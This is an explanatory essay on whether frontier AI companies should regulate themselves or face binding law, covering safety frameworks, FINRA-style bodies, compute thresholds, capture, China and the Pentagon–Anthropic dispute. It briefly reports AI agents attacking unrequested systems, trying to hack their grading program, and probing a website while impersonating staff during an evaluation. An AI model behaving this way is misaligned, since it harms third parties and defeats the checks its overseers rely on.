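# Corporate self-regulation of AI, and the argument that waiting could cost humanity its control

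## The two arguments and the terms they use

Corporate self-regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that the companies that build AI write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or as an industry, without a law that compels them. It remains the main check on the frontier companies, the few that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules".

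Some people argue that AI companies should keep regulating themselves because they understand the technology best. Others argue that governments must impose binding rules before AI surpasses human intelligence, because humans can impose rules on AI only for a limited time (the "closing window" claim).

### Degrees of self-regulation

The loosest kind of self-regulation is a company's own rulebook, usually a safety framework, which is a published policy that specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Each company can rewrite its own framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance regimes, notes that the companies report on themselves and that no institution can force them to change, delay or withdraw a model under these commitments.

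Companies can also agree on rules together. Enforcement then depends on reputation, contracts and pressure from other firms, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The closest thing to an industry-wide body is the Frontier Model Forum, through which members coordinate their risk management.

A stricter arrangement brings in outsiders to check compliance, who may be visiting auditors or embedded evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Beyond Training* does not count schemes with independent auditors as self-regulation, and acknowledges that this is a choice of definition. Whether the company is required to accept the outsiders seems a more useful test, because if it can dismiss them, the arrangement is still voluntary.

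The name "self-regulatory organisation" causes the most confusion. It refers to an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every brokerage firm must join, FINRA writes the rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves or changes them, and a broker who breaks them can face a fine or a permanent ban. Thomas distinguishes such a body from voluntary self-regulation by its statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, none of which the Frontier Model Forum has.

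Not everyone uses the words this way. The law professor Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, puts everything from voluntary codes to bodies with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions on one scale of self-regulation. An essay in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, recommends "self-regulation" for AI and gives FINRA as its most salient example. So two people who both praise self-regulation may want different things. An arrangement can also move from one category to another over time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how authority over American finance gradually moved from private bodies to the SEC, while the private bodies kept doing much of the daily work.

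Ordinary law is at the far end. Under it, a public agency sets the requirements and can stop a product from reaching the market, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft.

### Alignment, superintelligence and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Lehane describes a misaligned model as one that pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or the boundaries set for it, which it can do without consciousness or malice. The example most people cited in late 2026 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

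Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches the range of human cognitive abilities. The term has had a second usage since September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An official American document on Super Intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot.

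Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Whether it has begun depends on how much of the loop must run without people. Lehane wrote on September 9, 2026 that *fully autonomous* recursive self-improvement was not happening. Amodei wrote three days later that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. The two statements are compatible, and Lehane also says AI already speeds up parts of the research.

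Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems. Official definitions differ in how lasting the state must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company that could not stop a model for one afternoon might meet that description. The definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, is stricter. It requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could leave humans without control even if no machine had gained any.

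### The case for self-regulation

Its defenders rarely set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. AI companies know the technology better than governments do, and can change their rules faster.
2. The companies have enough reason of their own to avoid disaster.
3. Government rules would cost more than they prevent.

So the companies should set and enforce the rules, and governments should hold back.

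Even people who want regulation grant much of the first premise. Thomas wants a supervised body with legal powers, but observes that the details a regulator would need about training and testing are trade secrets or insiders' know-how, and that government pay and hiring rules make those insiders hard to recruit. City Journal's essay goes further and claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules.

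David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's "AI czar" and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has given the second premise its bluntest defence. In a post of September 13, 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that AI companies face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. Caution is simply good business, on this view. Gavoor supplies a different motive: firms that govern themselves well reduce the threat that the state will do it for them. (That motive needs a credible threat of law, which sits awkwardly with a promise that no law is coming.)

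Sacks cites competition with China to support the third premise. In June, Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported his view that the United States led by only six to nine months and could lose the race if it created an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration. He also fears regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In this case, it would do so by keeping out smaller competitors.

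The argument depends most on the second premise. The companies' superior knowledge protects the public only if they use it for that purpose, and whether regulation costs too much depends on how much harm the companies would do without it.

### The case against delay

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Humans can impose rules on AI only while they hold the means to enforce them.
2. AI may take those means away soon.
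3. Humans could not undo the loss.
4. Voluntary restraint will not suffice in the meantime.

So governments should adopt binding rules now, while they still can.

People mean different things when they speak of a window. Lehane describes a closing window in which to establish safeguards "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, writes of a "precious window before AGI arrives" (Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). Neither phrase implies that humans will become unable to impose rules. Institutions that fall behind can sometimes catch up, although the delay does damage. The stronger claim is that no court or army will be able to restrain AI systems or whoever commands them. The third premise depends on this stronger claim, because only it implies that the effects of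 delay can't be undone.

The same gap appears in the definition of loss of control, which describes recovery as "extremely costly or impossible". Someone who thinks recovery would be costly has an ordinary reason to hurry and can weigh it against the harm a bad law would do, while someone who thinks recovery would be impossible will accept a good deal of bad law to avoid the risk.

The two arguments conflict on the fourth premise, which comes close to denying that companies have enough reason of their own to avoid disaster. Elsewhere they are compatible. A person can believe both that companies know the most and that the law should bind them. Thomas's proposal rests on both beliefs, since it has the industry draft the rules and the government give them force. Someone else could accept that time to act is running out and still oppose a particular bill because it would entrench the wrong rules.

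### Two appeals to speed

Both sides complain that law is slow. Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, writes that regulations become outdated faster than the technology they are meant to control, and concludes that industry should regulate itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". He concludes that legislators should start now.

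The two arguments concern different delays. Passing a first law takes years, which is a reason to begin early. Because amending it also takes years, there is reason to keep technical detail out of the statute and let a faster body supply it. American finance already does this. According to Thomas, minor changes to a self-regulatory organisation's rules take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Slow legislation is therefore a reason to have no law at all only if an early law would also probably target the wrong risks and be hard to repeal. Amodei took roughly this view of 2023 and 2024. He thought detailed rules would miss the real dangers, and he supported transparency requirements instead. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

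### Who acts for humanity

Writers on both sides invoke humanity, but no institution represents it. A government answers at best to its own citizens, and a company answers to its owners, whatever its charter says. OpenAI (2026) describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits "all of humanity", but humanity has no vote on its board. The company seems aware of this difficulty, since *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that governments, workers, researchers and the public should shape AI's future, rather than any single company. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* asks whether voluntary self-governance can amount to legitimate authority even when companies pursue it in good faith. It notes that officials and executives negotiated the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 without public deliberation or a vote in Congress.

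An international body would have a better claim, but the current proposals start in Washington. Hassabis wants an American standards body to grow into a shared international framework. Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate first and then approach China. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

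If one company or government kept firm control of a superintelligence, the system would not be "outside anyone's control", and the *International AI Safety Report* would not call the situation a loss of control. Yet nearly everyone on Earth would have lost any say. The argument against delay shows at most that some humans must stay in charge, and it takes a further argument to show that the public should.

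### Who holds which position in December 2026

The Trump administration favours self-policing. On September 29 the president signed a voluntary accord with six companies and praised their "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported, while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Two weeks earlier, Sacks had told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He does want product liability law to discipline the industry, Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, which means relying on courts after harm occurs rather than on an agency to prevent it. He rejects even the FINRA model, which he called a "Trojan horse" in August, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

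Others in the administration have been less firm. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement. The accord also mentions possible future laws. Still, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, judged in mid-November that the administration wanted light-touch regulation and that Congress would have to override a veto to pass any strict bill. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

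The heads of the leading companies now ask for some binding rules. Amodei had told the television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves, as Fortune (2026) recalled. By mid-July 2026 he, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan within five weeks, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called it the first time the three were on record in writing with the same diagnosis. All of them want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all want the United States to set the terms. They differ on who has the last word:

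- Amodei wants a federal power to block models, on the pattern of the FAA. Qualified third parties would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- Hassabis wants a body like FINRA, with funding mostly from industry. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved themselves, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market.
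- Altman wants an international forum under American leadership, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies both countries and companies.

Their position hardened in the autumn. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call to slow development, although Altman added that companies need not wait for legislation before they start. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

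Some critics trust neither the companies nor the rules they propose. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) grants that Amodei is sincere, but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic and that inspectors inside banks are effective only because the government puts them there. Beier and MacCarthy (*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, 2026) reject both industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before release, and want civil society and people affected by AI to have a say in the rules. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law".

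A last group wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause, so that "superhuman" systems would not escape control. People in this group accept most of the case against delay, but they disagree with Amodei and Hassabis about the remedy, because testing and licensing would still let the companies build superintelligence once their models passed.

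## Why companies might write better rules than governments

The claim that companies know more about AI than governments do, and can act on it sooner, predates ChatGPT. Leung (2019) argued in a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, that states are ill-equipped to lead while the rules are still taking shape, that private laboratories are better placed, and that the laboratories have at least some reason to lead in the public's interest.

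She granted that only states can pass laws and that they have the clearest mandate to provide public goods. But she objected that laws treat a technology as if it were standing still, and that judging one as uncertain as AI takes in-house expertise. Governments without that expertise tend either to restrict AI out of fear or to do too little too late. A laboratory watches its own models develop. If it belongs to a multinational, it can also apply one rule across many countries, which no national government can do.

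One of Leung's precedents came from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order began screening orders for malicious customers on their own initiative, and a couple of years later the US government adopted the practice as policy. She expected the state to follow firms in AI too. She called firms "insufficient" and hoped for a regime that was "private sector-led, but publicly engaged and publicly accountable". Five years later she was working at OpenAI and was one of six lead authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough.

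Gavoor, writing in 2026, worries more about the American government's growing weakness than its slowness. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Companies have more ways to challenge agency rules, and agencies must follow stricter procedures when they try to punish companies. Federal AI policy changes with each president, while the states pass conflicting laws. He expects industry bodies with real rulebooks to do much of the governing in the near term, because little else can. City Journal recommends his paper to technology executives as something close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

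Gavoor's diagnosis fits agencies that have to stretch old or vague statutes. It applies less to a new law in which Congress states an agency's powers clearly, and it doesn't apply to the European Union. His plan also involves the government, which would reward good self-regulation through its purchasing and could later write the industry's rules into law. Congress put pilots and aircraft under federal rules in 1926, 23 years after the first flight, so City Journal overstates how slow regulators were when it counts 50 years from the Wright brothers to the FAA.

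Self-regulation is faster than legislation, but mainly in its loosest form, where each company sets its own rules. A single company can change its rulebook in days if its managers agree, though it can loosen rules as quickly as it tightens them. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, prefer voluntary standards that many parties negotiate in the open. They call this the most promising "second-best" approach, since practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach. Consulting more people makes an industry's rules more trustworthy, but it also takes time, which weakens the industry's claim to be quicker than a legislature.

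### How a legal threshold went out of date

The best evidence that AI law ages badly comes from rules based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. Compute thresholds are attractive because they single out the few potentially dangerous systems and leave the great majority of models alone, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model does.

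The line works only if more capable models need more training compute, and by 2025 other things were adding capability too. One was inference compute, which a model uses to work on a task after training, for instance by reasoning for longer. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would perform roughly like one trained with 10<sup>26.8</sup> if it used 10,000 times the usual inference compute, because four extra orders of magnitude of inference count for about 2.8 of training. That is above both legal thresholds, without any further training. But Ord notes that many techniques stop helping at some point, and that the extra thinking helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics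 and programming. Neither the order nor the Act attaches any duty to inference compute, according to *Beyond Training*.

Better training methods also weakened compute thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained what Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, called the best open pretrained model of its time with a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, the next best. Meta put the compute for its largest Llama 3 model at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so that model was above the European threshold while DeepSeek's better model was below it. OpenAI used less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it got better returns from post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training on text, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains.

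The threshold has also become too broad. Compute for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while the legal threshold has not changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier by then.

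Legislators foresaw some of this. The AI Act counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the production of synthetic training data towards the total, whereas the American order left the treatment of fine-tuning unclear, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms. But in April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. So the obstacle was getting officials to use their power to amend the threshold quickly. In the United States, the threshold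 had little time to become outdated because Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In this example, Gavoor is right that legal text can age faster than the technology, but the part that aged was a compute threshold used as a proxy for danger. *Beyond Training* still describes the threshold as useful for a first screen to find models that need closer review, and Anderljung and colleagues advised in 2023 that the scope of regulation should take account of more than compute. Companies' safety frameworks already do better here because they base safeguards on a model's capabilities. A law could do the same, but it would need someone outside the company who can measure those capabilities.

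### Whether governments can learn enough

Defenders of self-regulation can cite the government's own lawyers, who told a federal judge in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers were trying to win a case, and the department might still be able to test a model that it can't inspect like hardware. Still, their statement makes it harder for the government to claim that its regulators are ready.

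Other parts of government have been building this expertise. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, after putting £100 million into the task force that preceded it, and hired senior researchers from the leading laboratories. Leung became its chief technology officer. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Public bodies can evidently recruit people who understand frontier models and have them test unreleased ones. But both institutes began with no legal right to examine models, so what they could test, and for how long, depended on agreements with the companies. Governments can also get expertise from people they don't employ. The European Commission's *New JRC collection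 of external scientific reports* (2025) relied on outside scientists to present methods for assessing the compute, capabilities and risks of general-purpose models.

Law can also transfer some of the knowledge from companies to governments. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the risks and report serious incidents. Anderljung and colleagues recommend disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. These measures work well for information a company can write down, such as test results, but less well for the judgement of the engineers who ran the tests. Regulators also need a way to catch false reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check even the training compute that developers declare.

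An essay introduced by LawAI, a legal research institute, assumes that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, and infers that society can't wait until such AI arrives to begin. If that is right, a government's lack of expertise today is a reason to hire and train people now, whatever one thinks about binding rules. A government that leaves AI to companies because it lacks experts will probably still lack them later.

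Companies see their models first, but they don't fully understand them either. Anderljung and colleagues describe an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and users can find new ways to improve a model after its release. The autumn's attacks by AI agents on systems that nobody had asked them to attack surprised the company that trained the agents. Outside testers have been surprised too. In October 2026, during an evaluation involving the firm Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff on three occasions, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. No private data was lost.

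Companies still have the weights (the numbers that determine what a model does), the logs and most of the experts, so a regulator who ignored them would write bad rules. But that advantage supports a narrower conclusion, that many of the technical methods are better left to companies. Law can leave the methods to them by setting only the required outcome. A statute might, for example, require that a model give amateurs no meaningful help with biological weapons, while the developer decides whether to filter the training data, train the model to refuse or block dangerous requests. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes early and detailed AI regulation, recommends performance-based standards to replace existing rules that assume a human is doing the work. But nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a developer met the standard, so the law has to rely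 on tests, which also become outdated.

An expert may be able to estimate that a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, but doesn't know better than anyone else whether the public should bear that risk in return for the benefits. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* similarly describes most AI rules as "deeply value-laden choices" rather than technical ones. Knowing more also doesn't give a company a motive to use that knowledge for others. The Regulatory Review, which is sympathetic to private experimentation with policy, concedes that a firm may have an incentive to keep quiet about a method that serves the public very well but hurts its business.

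### What a bad law could cost

The remaining arguments for leaving the rules to companies concern the damage a mistaken law could do, most directly through delay. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Scholars Argue Federal Preemption Key to AI Innovation* (2025) warns that premature, prescriptive rules could stifle AI before anyone knows what it can do. Suppose a new model would help researchers develop a treatment that saves 12,000 lives a year. If a 30-day test before release (the longest that Hassabis proposes) delayed the treatment by 30 days, about 1,000 people would die who might have lived. With a licence that took two years, the number would be 24,000. These deaths are hard to notice because nobody can name the patients, and a regulator who is blamed only for approving dangerous products will tend to be too cautious.

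This objection is serious for slow licensing but much weaker for a short test, because drug development takes years and a month's delay at the start may have disappeared by the end. Its strength also depends on which models the law covers. A rule for a handful of frontier models leaves hospitals free to use all the others, while a broad law on every use of AI in health care could do a lot of harm without reducing the risk of losing control.

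Legislators can sometimes retreat from a mistake. Colorado passed a broad AI act, and in April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block it. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that the US Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, that the state's attorney general agreed the same day to suspend enforcement, and that the court blocked the law within three more days. By June, Colorado's legislators were replacing it with a narrower one. The reversal was quick, but few opponents of a law can count on the federal government's help. A federal statute that suited the largest companies might last much longer.

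#### Regulatory capture

A law regulating AI could be vulnerable to regulatory capture. This usually begins when regulators depend on a few companies to explain the technology, which may lead them to see the problem as those companies do. The companies can then propose safeguards they already have, and a requirement that costs a large company 1% of its budget may be more than a newcomer can afford.

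Hardcore Software, a newsletter by the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, applies this to AI. He argues that a leading company that asks for regulation probably believes that it is far ahead and that it knows where the technology is going. Regulation would then make the market harder to enter and define it on the company's terms. His examples illustrate how often companies are wrong about where technology is going. When AT&T settled its antitrust case in 1982, it kept long distance, which it thought was the future, and gave up its local telephone companies, and with them the mobile market. Microsoft later misjudged where the web browser was heading.

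Sinofsky tells these stories to warn against regulation, but they are equally a problem for self-regulation. AT&T and Microsoft had expert staff and saw the data first, but still misread their own industries. If leading companies are poor judges of where technology is going, that is a reason not to let them write the rules alone.

Self-regulation doesn't remove the danger of capture either. An incumbent might spend years trying to influence an agency, but in an industry body it can vote on the rules itself. Gavoor accepts that antitrust law is the main legal limit on his proposal, because competitors who agree on rules can also use them to restrict supply or shut out rivals. A public agency at least answers to people outside the industry. The better protections against capture are duties that apply only above a certain size or capability, public reasons for each rule, and seats for smaller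 firms and outsiders when the rules are written. Capture is still a good reason to distrust a particular bill drafted by the largest companies, and Amodei's and Hassabis's plans deserve that scrutiny.

#### Competition with China

Concern about China has been the most influential objection in Washington. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation* argues for rules that preserve America's competitive advantage, and Sacks thought in June that the lead was only six to nine months. The argument is that American regulation would slow American companies, that Chinese companies would not slow down as much, and that Chinese leadership in AI would be worse than whatever the regulation prevents. For anyone who fears a superintelligence under an authoritarian government, the argument concerns humanity's future as well as trade.

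The strength of this argument depends on how much a given law would slow developers down. If the American lead over China is six months, a 30-day test uses up at most a sixth of it, and less if the developer can keep training its next model during the test. A licence that takes a year would use up all of it. The argument is therefore strong against slow or open-ended approval but weak against disclosure, incident reporting or short tests. A law could also require Chinese models to pass the same tests before they enter the American market, as Hassabis proposes. China has itself required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023.

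The harder problem for Sacks is that the argument applies equally to any self-regulation that works. A company that voluntarily holds back a model for three months loses the same three months to China as one that a regulator stops. Self-regulation preserves the lead only if the companies' rules never delay anything important. Anyone who wants companies to slow down by choice when their models frighten them, as Sacks has said they can, has already accepted giving up some of the lead for safety. DeepSeek's low training costs make that lead harder to rely on, whatever Washington decides, because efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of computing power.

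### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A last objection is that regulating AI gives the state more power, which it may use for its own ends. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic comes closest to testing this. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He wrote in January that the restrictions came from an understanding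 of "how these particular models behave". Anthropic was using its knowledge of the model it had built to decide what that model could safely do.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated the company as too dangerous to use, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI had made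 its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Texas Public Radio.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first, and that the designation went beyond the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that came after two of the three actions Anthropic had challenged. The Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere.

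The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case on September 25 and upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they based their decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions it dislikes. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full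 court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026).

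The Pentagon's position has some merit, partly because Anthropic was not elected to decide how the United States fights. Thayer (2026) also argues, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

Even so, the dispute shows how a government's control of AI can differ from humanity's. If Claude had monitored Americans on a large scale, officials would have controlled it, not the people it monitored. A law that lets an agency block a dangerous model also gives a hostile administration a way to threaten companies, and a company that depends on the agency's approval may hesitate to refuse a request.

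The state can intervene in AI companies even without an AI law. Hegseth acted under existing procurement statutes and threatened to use a law from 1950. The law also protected Anthropic in California, through the Constitution and the limits that Congress had written into one of those statutes. The case is a good argument for any bill that creates an AI regulator to include narrow powers, written reasons and quick access to a court. Anthropic's restrictions also needed legal backing, because once the Pentagon was running the model, the company had only a contract and no technical means to enforce them. Congress could forbid the two uses for every agency and supplier, whereas Anthropic could only refuse to provide its own product, and Hegseth had already pointed out that he had many other vendors.

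## What gives a company reason to restrain itself

A company that knows how to make its models safer still needs a reason to pay for it. President Trump offered one when he announced the voluntary accord in September, saying "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A big enough disaster could indeed bankrupt any of them, but whether that risk makes them careful enough depends on how much of the harm would fall on the company itself. A company would bear a much larger share of the harm from an AI agent that deletes a customer's files than from a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

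### Customers and reputation

Customers push a company hardest to be careful when they are the ones who get hurt. A business whose AI agent deletes its records will complain, demand compensation and look at rival products. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, calls such events product accidents. He sees little need for new policy to prevent them, because the market and the courts already give companies reason to take care. He worries more about accidents that hurt people who never bought the product. A drug company has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen, and may object if the model also refuses its own chemists.

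Misalignment falls in between. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into other people's computers, since they might get the blame, so Sacks has a point when he says that customers punish unpredictable models. But they can punish only what they notice, which is mostly how a model does on their own tasks.

Reputation gives a company a broader reason to restrain itself, because the public can turn against it for harming someone else. In late September, the day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Altman said on television that the company wanted to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

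However, a company shares part of its reputation with its rivals. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects that a comparable AI accident would do the same. Suppose an accident would cost the industry $500 billion in business, of which the company responsible would lose $100 billion. That company has no commercial reason to count the other $400 billion when it decides how much to spend on prevention. A company's reputation also depends on how safe it looks, and one that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds may get worse headlines than one that never looked.

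### Recruitment and the race to the top

Amodei argued in November that competition can also make companies safer. He accepts that there is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might. But he thinks a "Race to the Top" counteracts it, as companies copy each other's safety practices to win staff, customers and trust.

Amodei says that job candidates spread responsible practices from one company to another. When a researcher turns down other offers because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks the researcher to tell those companies why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. The effect is strongest when the company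 setting the example leads the field, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

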